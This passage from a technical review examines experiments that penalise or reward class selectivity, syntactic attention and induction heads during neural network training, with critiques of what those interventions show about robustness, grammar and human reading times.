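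These checks mostly concern the drop in accuracy from rewarding selectivity, and there are no comparable controls for the gain from penalizing it. All the networks used the same weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If ResNet18 was under-regularized on Tiny ImageNet, almost any extra regularizer might have helped it. Retuning the weight decay of the ordinary networks would show whether the selectivity penalty adds anything beyond the benefit of standard regularization.

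### Penalising a closely related index

The most informative comparison for the gain is an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos replaced the selectivity index with d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a unit's activations separate its preferred class from the others:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{max} + \sigma^2_{-max}\right)} + \varepsilon}$$

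d′ has the same numerator as the selectivity index, but its denominator measures how much the activations vary within each group. Across units, d′ and selectivity had a rank correlation of 0.83 in ResNet18 and 0.90 in ResNet20. Raising d′ again harmed accuracy quickly, and lowering it had milder effects. But lowering it did not improve accuracy in ResNet18.

Leavitt and Morcos emphasised that raising either index did more harm than lowering it. But lowering the selectivity index improved performance and lowering d′ did not, which matters at least as much for the claim that selectivity is harmful. If ordinary networks do worse because their units prefer particular classes too strongly, one would expect a penalty on d′ to help as well. Either the gain depends on something specific to the selectivity index, or the d′ penalty had harmful effects that cancelled the benefit.

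Adding a constant to a unit's activations changes its selectivity but not its d′, which suggests what that specific change might be. If every activation of the unit with averages 0.9 and 0.1 rises by 1, the averages become 1.9 and 1.1, and selectivity falls from 0.8 to 0.27. The gap between the averages is still 0.8 and the variances haven't changed, so d′ stays the same. The next layer can subtract the constant, so no information is lost. A network could therefore remove much of the selectivity penalty by raising its units' baseline activity, which would not reduce a d′ penalty.

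A raised baseline can't fully explain the drop in selectivity, because the researchers' second index, precision, also fell. Precision is the share of the images that most strongly activate a unit that belong to the most common class among them. It depends only on how the unit ranks the images, so adding a constant to the unit's activations doesn't change it. The mutual information between single units and the class, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, also changed with selectivity. So the penalty did reduce the units' preference for particular classes, but it may also have raised their baselines, and either change could have affected accuracy.

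### Selectivity hidden in combinations of units

A small example shows how selectivity could move into combinations of units. Take two units, a and b, and two classes. Unit a outputs 1 for the first class and 0 for the second, and unit b does the reverse, so each has a selectivity of 1. Now replace them with two mixtures:

$$u = 0.6a + 0.4b, \qquad v = 0.4a + 0.6b$$

For the first class, u is 0.6 and v is 0.4. For the second class the values swap. Each mixture has a selectivity of (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.2. Yet the next layer can recover the original units exactly, because

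$$a = 3u - 2v, \qquad b = -2u + 3v$$

The selectivity score has fallen by four fifths, but the network has lost no information. If a selectivity penalty did only this, unchanged accuracy would not show whether the network depends on class-selective features.

The mixed version is more sensitive to noise. If u and v carry independent noise of the same size, the weights 3 and −2 multiply its standard deviation by √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. Before mixing, if the noise in each unit has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from the correct value of a, and errors almost never happen. After mixing and recovery, the threshold is only 1.4 standard deviations away, and about 8% of readings fall on the wrong side. Two networks can therefore have equal accuracy when there is little noise and very different accuracy when there is more.

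Leavitt and Morcos tested for hidden selectivity in two ways. One used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for linear combinations of units in one network that match linear combinations in another. If one network's activations are a reversible linear mixture of the other's, as u and v are of a and b, the CCA distance between them is zero. Networks trained from different seeds are never exactly alike, so as a baseline the researchers measured the distance between the two networks in each of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 networks trained with the same penalty. They compared this with the distance in the 400 pairs of one penalised and one ordinary network.

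The distances between penalised and ordinary networks were larger than the other set of distances for every penalty in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty. The two sets should have been similar if the penalty had only mixed the units.

This makes it unlikely that the penalised networks were simply linear mixtures of ordinary ones. However, if ordinary networks differ more among themselves than penalised networks do, that alone would make the distances between the two groups larger than the distances among penalised networks. A second baseline, made from pairs of ordinary networks, would show whether this is the case. A larger distance also doesn't show that selective combinations have gone, since a network could keep them and change in other respects. The CCA result is evidence of possible side effects too, because it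 means the penalty changed the representation in ways that remixing the units can't undo, and some of those changes may not involve selectivity.

The other test searched for selectivity directly. For each layer, the researchers looked for the set of linear combinations with the highest mean selectivity. They required the combinations to be orthonormal, meaning at right angles to each other and of length one. Without that restriction, the search could have returned the most selective direction repeatedly. They fitted the combinations on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. The search recovered less selectivity under stronger penalties, except in the last two convolutional layers.

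Leavitt and Morcos called the result an upper bound on the selectivity that a linear projection could recover, but it is a bound only for orthonormal projections. The recovery weights in the example, (3, −2) and (−2, 3), are not at right angles, so the search couldn't have used them together, although the next layer of a network could.

The search also maximised the mean selectivity over all directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so ten good directions would be enough to tell them apart, and a layer with dozens of units could keep those ten while the mean fell. The index doesn't work with negative numbers, so the researchers had to shift each direction's activations to make the lowest zero. With this shift, a few extreme images can make a useful direction look unselective. For example, if a direction averages 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, but a single image gives −1, the shifted averages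 are 2 and 1, and the index drops from 1 to 0.33.

The exception in the last two layers is expected. A classifier's outputs are linear combinations of its last hidden features, so an accurate network must have combinations of units there that separate the classes. Removing this selectivity from the end of the network would also remove the accuracy. The experiment therefore supports a claim about single units throughout the network, and a weaker claim about combinations of units in the earlier layers.

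Both tests also miss nonlinear information. Suppose two units are each active for half the images of either class. For one class, they are always both active or both silent, and for the other, exactly one of them is active. Each unit averages 0.5 for both classes, so its selectivity is zero, and any linear combination of the two units also has the same average for both classes. But the two units together identify the class perfectly, and a later layer that can compute nonlinear functions could use them. Leavitt and Morcos themselves raised a similar possibility, that correlations between unselective units might help the network distinguish classes.

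If class information survives in this form, networks still don't need selective single units. But they may well need some kind of class-specific signal, and the experiment isn't evidence against that.

### What the index counts as selective

A separate criticism is that a high score can give a misleading impression of how selective a unit is. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) reached this conclusion about both precision and the index used here, after comparing four measures on AlexNet and finding no unit that was completely selective for one class.

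In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to units in two more networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that other researchers had described as object detectors. A good detector should respond to most images of its object and to few others. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate, or both. Gale and colleagues recommended measures from signal detection theory, which account for both kinds of error.

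In an example from Leavitt and Morcos, a unit that responds to ten images of cats and to nothing else has a selectivity index of 1. But CIFAR-10's test set contains 1,000 cats, so as a cat detector the unit misses 99% of them. Its precision is 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.10.

This criticism matters more for the experiment that rewards selectivity than for the one that penalizes it. When rewarding selectivity lowers accuracy, the networks may have learned units with a high selectivity index but poor hit rates. The result would then show that such units are a poor basis for classification, and a network full of reliable detectors might do much better. Penalizing selectivity would remove reliable detectors too, because they would also have a high index.

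The criticism also weakens the check with a second index, precision, which Gale and colleagues consider misleading too. Leavitt and Morcos avoided some of the alternatives because those measures relate a unit's activity to whether the network classifies the image correctly, so a change in accuracy would by itself change the measured selectivity. The d′ experiment avoids this problem and is closer to what Gale and colleagues recommend. It is also the version in which lowering the index brought no gain.

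### Corrupted images and deliberate attacks

In October 2020 the same two researchers reported a second experiment, which used the regularizer to study robustness. In networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%. Raising selectivity made networks more vulnerable to corruption.

The penalty also raised accuracy on clean images, from 51.57% to 53.60%, which might explain part of this gain. If accuracy on corrupted images had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 13.5% to about 14%. It rose to 17%, so the improvement on clean images probably explains only a small part of the gain. The doubts about side effects apply here too.

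The result was the opposite for adversarial robustness. Attackers often use the network's own gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, to decide how to alter an image. The higher a network's selectivity, the harder it was to fool this way.

Spreading a class signal over more units can make a network more robust to random noise but less robust to an attacker, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a class score depends on a single unit with a weight of 1. Random noise of size e in that unit changes the score by about e, and so does an attacker who can shift the unit by e. Now suppose the same signal is spread over 100 units with weights of 0.08. If each unit has independent noise of size e, the noise mostly cancels out and changes the score by about 0.08 × √100 × e, or 0.8e, which is slightly less than before. An attacker who can shift all 100 units by e in the harmful direction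 changes the score by 0.08 × 100 × e, or 8e, which is eight times as much as before.

The effect of mixing on sensitivity to noise depends on where the noise enters, which is why the mixing example seems to predict a different result. There, the less selective version was more sensitive because the noise arose in the mixed units and the recovery weights amplified it. A corrupted photograph introduces noise at the input, before any mixing. If a and b are already noisy when the network mixes them, 3u − 2v returns the noisy a with no added noise. Robustness to corrupted images therefore can't show whether the network had hidden its selectivity in linear mixtures. Adding noise directly to the hidden units would be a better test.

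The researchers' explanation relies on two measurements. The first is a layer's dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary across images. Early layers with lower selectivity had higher dimensionality. Adversarial images also increased early-layer dimensionality more than corrupted images did.

The researchers also measured each unit's gradient with respect to the input, which describes how the unit's activation responds to small changes in the pixels. This gradient varied more between images and between units in highly selective networks, while units in less selective networks took part more consistently across images. The researchers concluded that this consistency creates a larger "attack surface", because an attacker can disturb more units on any given image.

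The account is plausible, and the 100-unit case shows that the reasoning can work. But the researchers changed selectivity and then observed dimensionality and gradient variability, without changing either of those separately. Both could be side effects of the regularizer that don't contribute to the loss of robustness. The two findings about dimensionality also concern different quantities, since one is about how many directions a network uses and the other is about how much that number grows when someone alters the images. A network could use many directions to begin with and still gain few under attack. A better test would be to train networks with equal selectivity but different early-layer dimensionality, and then attack them.

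The result shows that whether selectivity is beneficial depends on the kind of robustness an engineer needs, which accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal. Concern about fog and camera noise is some reason to penalise selectivity, but concern about attackers is some reason not to.

### Does robustness also lower selectivity?

The researchers also examined networks trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image to improve robustness to corruption. These networks were more robust and less selective. Since penalising selectivity had earlier increased robustness, they concluded that each property causally affects the other.

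The AugMix result shows only that AugMix training affects both robustness and selectivity, which fits at least three causal explanations. Robustness might lower selectivity, as the researchers proposed. AugMix might instead lower selectivity, which then improves robustness. Or AugMix might be a common cause of both changes, with neither property affecting the other. For example, it might lower selectivity by exposing units to more varied versions of every class, and separately improve robustness by teaching the network to ignore blur.

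The claim that robustness lowers selectivity is also hard to interpret literally. Researchers measure robustness on a finished network, so it results from the network's weights and can't change them. A more defensible claim is that training that favours robust solutions also tends to favour less selective ones. To support this, researchers would need to increase robustness by several unrelated methods and find that selectivity fell each time. If it fell only with AugMix, a better explanation would be that AugMix separately raises robustness and lowers selectivity.

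The selectivity regularizer could help separate the other two possibilities. Researchers could train networks with AugMix while rewarding selectivity just enough to keep it at its ordinary level. If robustness still rose by the full amount, lower selectivity would not be necessary for the gain. If the gain disappeared, it would be more likely that AugMix improves robustness by lowering selectivity, although the reward might have harmed robustness in some other way.

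No replication or direct extension of either experiment appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Beyond topography* (2025), which studies a topographic regularizer that encourages neighbouring units on a grid to behave alike. The paper reports that the regularizer improved robustness in small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and that one version of it produced units that responded to a broader range of inputs, particularly at low strengths. The selectivity experiment also found broader responses together with greater robustness to corruption. But the regularizer acts on the similarity between neighbours, so the broader responses could again be a by-product of whatever made the networks robust.

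## When the property is needed: class selectivity and syntactic attention during training

Leavitt and Morcos applied their regularizer throughout training, so their design can't distinguish a property the network always uses from one it needs only while it is learning. Two later studies switched a penalty on or off partway through training. One penalised class selectivity in image classifiers, and the other penalised attention between grammatically related words in a language model. In both, the penalty's effect depended heavily on when it was active.

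### The early spike in selectivity

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and calculated the selectivity index after every epoch (one full pass through the training images). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's blocks of layers. In the first three blocks, it then fell for three to five epochs before slowly settling at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. In the last block, which feeds the output, it stayed at about 0.7.

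They also ablated units at various points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from ablating units in random order. In the first and third blocks, ablating selective units reduced the network's current accuracy by a larger proportion early in training than later. The trend was less clear in the second block. At every epoch, though, ablating random units in these three blocks did more damage than ablating selective ones.

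### Penalising selectivity from the start or later

To test whether the spike matters for learning, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three blocks at α = −20, with five seeds per setting. When the penalty began at epoch 0, on the untrained network, it prevented the spike, and accuracy stayed well below normal on both training images and new ones. When it began at epoch 5, accuracy was almost normal, and starting it at any epoch from 1 to 4 also did hardly any harm. A weaker penalty, α = −1, made little difference whenever it began. Two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, also did worse when the strong penalty began at epoch 0 than when it began at epoch 5.

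The networks with the late penalty are another example of trained networks that don't need their usual selectivity, at least outside the last block. Some of the damage Leavitt and Morcos saw from strong penalties may therefore have come from penalising untrained networks. But Leavitt and Morcos also penalised the last layers, so timing is not the only difference between the experiments.

The harm from the early penalty is harder to interpret, because the penalty did more in the first epoch than prevent the spike. An untrained network that spreads its guesses evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, so the penalty starts out on the same scale as the task loss. Almost any penalty that strong might disrupt a network that has not yet learned anything. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated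 property from epoch 0 would show how much of the harm is specific to selectivity.

Weight decay, an ordinary regularizer, also matters mostly early in training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, applying weight decay for only part of that time. Weight decay during the first 100 epochs worked as well as weight decay throughout. Delaying it by 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, and adding it even later brought no benefit, though it changed the size of the weights. So it is not surprising that a late selectivity penalty changes selectivity without changing accuracy much. The timing mattered less for data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images).

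Rewarding selectivity early in training lowered accuracy. With α at +10 or +20 for the first four epochs, selectivity in the first three blocks rose close to 1 and accuracy was much worse. Smaller rewards of +1 and +5, applied to all four blocks for either one or four epochs, also lowered accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by themselves. But both the penalty and the reward also made the network predict a few classes too often during the early epochs. If the regularizer disturbed early learning whichever way it pushed selectivity, that would also explain why both did harm.

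### Recovery and critical periods

When Ranadive and colleagues kept the penalty on from epoch 0, the network had still not recovered its lost accuracy after 60 epochs. When they lifted the penalty after the first four epochs, the network recovered by epoch 20. Lasting harm therefore required the penalty to start in the first epoch and to continue.

This recovery is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that selectivity is necessary during a "critical period" early in training. In biology, a critical period is a stage of development in which a temporary disruption does permanent damage. Kittens that cannot see through one eye early in life, for example, may never gain normal vision in it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, reported something similar in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 images at the start of training, then trained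 for another 160 epochs on sharp ones. Unless they removed the blur within 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than normal, up to three times as high. Turning the images upside down had no lasting effect, and replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Their explanation is that the network learns nothing about real images from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that real ones have no fine detail.

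This damage is less permanent than it looked. The learning rate in such experiments usually shrinks by 3% per epoch, so it falls to 16% of its starting value after 60 epochs of blur and below 2% after 140. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage in a ResNet-18, then recovered most of the lost accuracy by resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. A network that fails to recover under one training schedule may therefore recover under another. But a shrinking learning rate can't be the only cause of critical periods, because Achille and colleagues also found them with a constant one. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces them instead to the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

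Four epochs without the spike did not reveal a critical period for selectivity, as biologists define the term. The spike may have happened later, once the penalty was removed, and the network may need it at some point. Tracking selectivity after the penalty ends would show whether the spike happens then.

### Are selective neurons a vestige?

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network a "vestige" of the first epochs. They found that the activations of early and late layers were much more similar at the start of training than afterward, and took this as a sign that the network was close to linear at the start. They speculate that such a network learns a crude shortcut, in which early layers detect class signals and later layers pass them on. The network would rely on these signals less as it learned better features, but some would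 remain.

The idea fits the spike, the network's greater reliance on selective units early in training, and the limited harm from removing selectivity later. But removing a by-product that never had a function would also do little harm. It is unclear whether the selectivity in the finished network is left over from the spike. Researchers could test this by suppressing the spike for four epochs, then lifting the penalty and training to the end. If selectivity then settled at its usual level without a spike, something that continues throughout training must be producing it.

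A vestige may also have effects that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small one-layer models that classified familiar inputs correctly but classified unfamiliar ones by a crude rule based on the first symbol. The rule resembled a stage that many models passed through during training. The paper's proposed explanation is that the models had learned to suppress an early mechanism only on familiar inputs. If selective neurons are vestigial in this sense, researchers should test for their effects using images unlike those in the training set.

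### Attention that follows grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies when syntactic attention structure is needed during the training of BERT, a 2018 transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Syntactic attention structure is the specialisation of some attention heads in one grammatical relation each. In "wasps build ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly", the adjective that describes it, and another may link "nests" to "build", the verb whose object it is.

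They measured syntactic attention by using attention to predict the grammatical links between words in newspaper sentences. For each word, a head's prediction is the other word most strongly linked to it by attention, in either direction. The score is the share of words for which the prediction was right, using the best head for each grammatical relation. In ordinary training this score jumped, and soon afterwards BERT improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 0.5.

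That order of events does not show that the attention pattern caused the improvement in grammar. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran a parser, a program that labels grammatical relations, on the Wikipedia part of the training text and added a regularizer to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \left( \max_{h} a^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h} a^{h}_{ji} \right)$$

L_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, D(i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word i, and a^h_ij is the attention from word i to word j in head h. The maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it.

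The penalty uses the maximum over heads, so it acts only on the strongest head for each pair of words. A single head that puts 0.8 of its attention from "nests" on "ugly" adds 0.8 to the sum, but eight heads that put 0.1 each add only 0.1 in total. A model can therefore reduce the penalty by spreading its attention to neighbours over many heads. The grammar-guessing score could miss this, since it also relies on the best single head. The selectivity experiment had the same weakness, because class signals could survive in combinations of units.

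### What suppressing and promoting the structure did

Chen and colleagues trained BERT in four ways, with three seeds each. The table gives the averages after 100,000 training steps. Lower loss is better. The GLUE score is the average across a set of language-understanding tasks, after brief extra training on each.

| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
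| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

They conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, neither the jump in the structure nor the jump in grammar that normally follows it occurred. Releasing the penalty at different times changed when the structure jumped, and the improvement in grammar still came afterward.

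The table also supports their view because it shows that the penalty harmed grammar in particular. The promoted model was much worse than the suppressed one at predicting words, yet it did better on grammar. If the regularizer had merely made BERT a worse model, grammar scores should have fallen as the loss rose.

It is still too strong to call syntactic attention necessary. The suppressed model scored 0.17 above chance and the ordinary model 0.24, so about 70% of the measured ability survived. After 300,000 steps the suppressed model had fallen to 0.62 and the ordinary one was at 0.75, but each figure had a standard error of 0.05. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. A different way of training might also produce a good model without syntactic attention.

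### A competing strategy

Under the penalty, BERT's loss began to drop sharply after about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and the suppressed model was briefly ahead of both the ordinary and the promoted ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the penalty let BERT learn another strategy sooner, and that this strategy normally competes with syntactic attention. To identify it, they hid one word in passages of various lengths. The suppressed model improved first on the longest passages and later on shorter ones, and its attention was less concentrated on nearby words. It seemed to draw on the general content of a long passage rather than on the grammar around the missing word.

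The penalty may have directly created part of this strategy. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so discouraging attention between them also pushes attention towards distant words. Early progress with long passages therefore doesn't show that syntactic attention keeps ordinary BERT from using them more.

If the two strategies do compete, a short period of suppression might let BERT learn the long-range one first and add grammar afterwards. The fourth model tested this, and its loss of 1.75 was slightly lower than the ordinary model's 1.77. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but calculated from the table's rounded figures it is only 1.4 times its standard error. Chen and colleagues had also chosen to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which biases the comparison in the fourth model's favour. After 300,000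 steps both models had a loss of 1.55 and did not differ significantly in grammar or GLUE. Brief suppression may have sped up training, but there is no sign that it made the final model better.

Lifting the penalty at the wrong time made BERT worse than never applying it. The worst models were those whose penalty ended around step 6,000, just as the other strategy was emerging. When the penalty lasted longer, the jump in syntactic attention no longer appeared, but the damage was smaller. A researcher who tested only one release time could have concluded that temporary suppression helps, hurts badly or makes little difference, depending on the time chosen.

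### Testing the structure or blocking information

A transformer moves information between words only through attention. To fill in the missing word in "wasps build ugly ___", BERT has to use "build" and "ugly", but the regularizer discourages it from attending to those words. The suppressed model may have done worse at grammar because it lacked specialised heads, or because it had trouble getting information from the most useful words by any means. Only the first explanation supports the claim that the structure matters.

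Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could have affected some related factor. They reply that they targeted syntax closely, so the cause should be either the structure or something strongly associated with it. As evidence, they cite that grammatical ability kept following the structure when they changed the penalty's timing. But access to neighbouring words is also strongly associated with the structure, and lifting the penalty restores both at once, so changing the timing can't separate their effects.

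Two other penalties could help explain why BERT's grammatical ability falls when training suppresses syntactic attention. The first would discourage attention between random pairs of words that are as far apart as grammatical neighbours usually are. If grammatical ability fell just as much, the cause would be the blocking of local information in general. The second would leave total attention to grammatical neighbours unrestricted but force BERT to divide it evenly among heads. If grammatical ability still fell, that would suggest that BERT needs individual heads to specialise.

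The grammar test could also help show whether the penalty works by blocking information. In "these patients do respect themselves", a parser links both "patients" and "themselves" to "respect" but not to each other, so BERT can compare them directly without any penalty. A subject and its verb are linked, so the penalty does apply to them. If it works by blocking information, it should harm subject-verb agreement more than agreement between nouns and words like "themselves".

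### No correlation across seeds

Among 25 ordinary BERT models that differed only in their seed, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the structure and either the loss or the BLiMP score. Grammar could still depend on the structure, because all 25 models had it and beyond some threshold more of it may add nothing. The promoted models fit this explanation. Their grammar improved before the structure had finished growing, and after 300,000 steps they scored 0.77 on BLiMP, against 0.75 for ordinary training, a gap smaller than the ordinary score's standard error of 0.05. Comparing ordinary models can't show what happens when the structure is nearly absent, which is a good reason to intervene during training.

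*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) later found a similar result in a wider comparison of 32 language models of various designs, with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Researchers used probes to read sentence structure from each model's activations, but the probes' accuracy did not explain the model's accuracy on BLiMP. Although these probes don't measure attention, their results also show that grammatical structure detected inside a model is a poor predictor of how well the model handles grammar.

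### Do finished models still rely on these heads?

A model may need syntactic heads to learn grammar and then stop depending on them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested a trained GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it. Four of its heads link verbs to their subjects. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is...", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to "bed", then compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made". On their scale, 1 means the model continues as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 as if "bed" were. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

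Forcing four random heads to do the same had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, so on this measure the syntactic heads did not clearly matter more than random ones. On a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, which is weak evidence that they did. Timkey and Linzen suggest either that other parts of the model carry the same information or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training. They couldn't test the second idea because OpenAI never released GPT-2's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training.

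Models with public checkpoints show that a head's role can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in the small model Pythia-14M that attend to words that settle an ambiguous word's meaning. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the specialised heads present when such behaviour first appears overlap with the final set by only about a third.

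Some syntactic heads remain useful after training, though. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplifying three heads in the trained Pythia 1B improved or maintained its accuracy on BLiMP sentences like "what did she buy", in which the object comes before the verb. Researchers therefore have to test the vestige explanation separately for each head.

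### Fit to human reading times

Researchers have since used the regularizer from the BERT study to help test a different outcome, how well a language model predicts human reading times. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers compare the time spent on each word with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. They fit one regression with surprisal and one without, and the gain in fit measures how well the model predicts reading times. For many models this gain rises early in training and then falls, even as the model gets better at predicting text. In the Pythia models it peaks after about 2 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words).

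Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suspected that the fall in fit to human reading times is related to the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads. They tracked syntactic heads and induction heads, which copy earlier text, and changed when these heads appeared by training small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. The peak in fit shifted with the heads' appearance in three of four reading-time datasets, and the fit of a model with no attention layers never declined.

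Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the heads themselves worsen the fit by ablating one head at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each. They checked whether removing more specialised heads improved the fit more. In Pythia-70M, at 2 billion tokens, it did for copying heads on one collection, with a correlation of 0.7. But more than half of the checkpoints showed no significant correlation, and the signs were generally opposite in the GPT-2 and Pythia models. Aoyama and Wilcox also report that no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is puzzling because, by the standard formula, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads would easily remain significant after correction for their 200 tests. The inconsistency across models and checkpoints is a better reason to doubt that particular heads explain the decline.

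They then suppressed the heads while training two-layer GPT-2 models. One penalty targeted attention between grammatical neighbours, as in the BERT study, and another targeted copying. Each penalty changed the property it was meant to change. With the stronger syntactic penalty, the syntactic attention score hardly rose throughout training, and BLiMP scores also fell.

Models trained with syntactic suppression generally fit reading times better at the end of training. On the Natural Stories collection, the ordinary model's fit fell after the point when the heads normally appear, while the suppressed models' fit levelled off or kept improving. On the Dundee collection, the suppressed models peaked lower but declined less and finished ahead. Copying suppression had mixed effects. The exception was MECO, a collection of eye-tracking data, where suppressing copying made the fit worse at both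 strengths and the fit had not peaked when the heads appeared. Aoyama and Wilcox point to known errors in MECO, such as misaligned words, but they used a corrected version, so the errors may not explain the result.

Many of the suppressed models still declined somewhat. Aoyama and Wilcox caution that they may not have suppressed the whole transition, since accompanying changes, such as memorising rare words, could still have happened. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes their hypothesis harder to refute, because a complete halt to the decline would have supported it and a partial one can always be attributed to incomplete suppression. They also appear to have trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with the seed.

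A rival explanation doesn't involve specialised heads. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mostly reflect n-gram statistics, which predict a word from only the one or few words before it. In the Pythia models, the fit to reading times generally peaked when the model's predictions were most like an n-gram model's. The model without attention is just as consistent with this account, because it can base a prediction only on the current word. If they are right, penalising syntactic attention or copying might preserve the fit by keeping a model from making full use of context.

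The syntactic penalty may not have this effect, because suppressed BERT relied more on long passages. It would help to compare suppressed and ordinary GPT-2 models whose predictions are equally close to n-gram statistics. If the suppressed models still matched human readers better, the difference would have to come from the specialised heads or from something else that the penalty changed.

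## Copying heads in language models, changed through attention, loss and data

The syntactic attention studies all changed their property by penalising attention. If a property has a definite effect, that effect should be the same however researchers change the property. Researchers can check this with induction heads, which copy earlier text. They have tried to change these heads by penalising attention, leaving tokens out of the loss, adding training data and altering the architecture.

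### How an induction head copies

If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again a page later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position some information about the token just before it. The position of "Lovelace" therefore includes the information that "Ada" came before it. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of the token there. This works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training.

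To find these heads, researchers give a model s random tokens, repeat them, and measure how much each repeated token attends to the token that followed it the first time. The prefix-matching score of head h is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a^{h}_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where a^h is the attention from one position to another, as before. Take the sequence "cat blue seven cat blue", with s = 3. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention from the second "cat" on the first "blue", and 0.7 from the second "blue" on "seven", it scores 0.8. The score describes where a head attends, not whether the head then makes the token there more likely. Researchers have to measure copying separately, usually as accuracy in continuing the repeated sequence.

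Interest in these heads grew out of a hypothesis about in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured this ability as the loss on a text's 50th token minus the loss on its 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. The researchers proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. For example, a head that matched words with their translations could translate a sentence word by word.

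Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence from ablation for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence for large models. They also changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. But as in the BERT study, two things can change together without one causing the other. Their measure of in-context learning, which compares loss on the 500th token with loss on the 50th, is also biased toward their hypothesis. A text has more earlier material to repeat by the 500th token, so a model that learns only to copy will improve more there.

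### Penalising the attention pattern

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to suppress induction heads by adding their mean prefix-matching score to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\text{score}(h)$$

L_words is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and N is the number of heads in the model.

The researchers first calculated the score on random repeated sequences, which they gave the model alongside its ordinary training text. The model overfitted to these sequences, and it still showed the attention pattern and copied on natural text.

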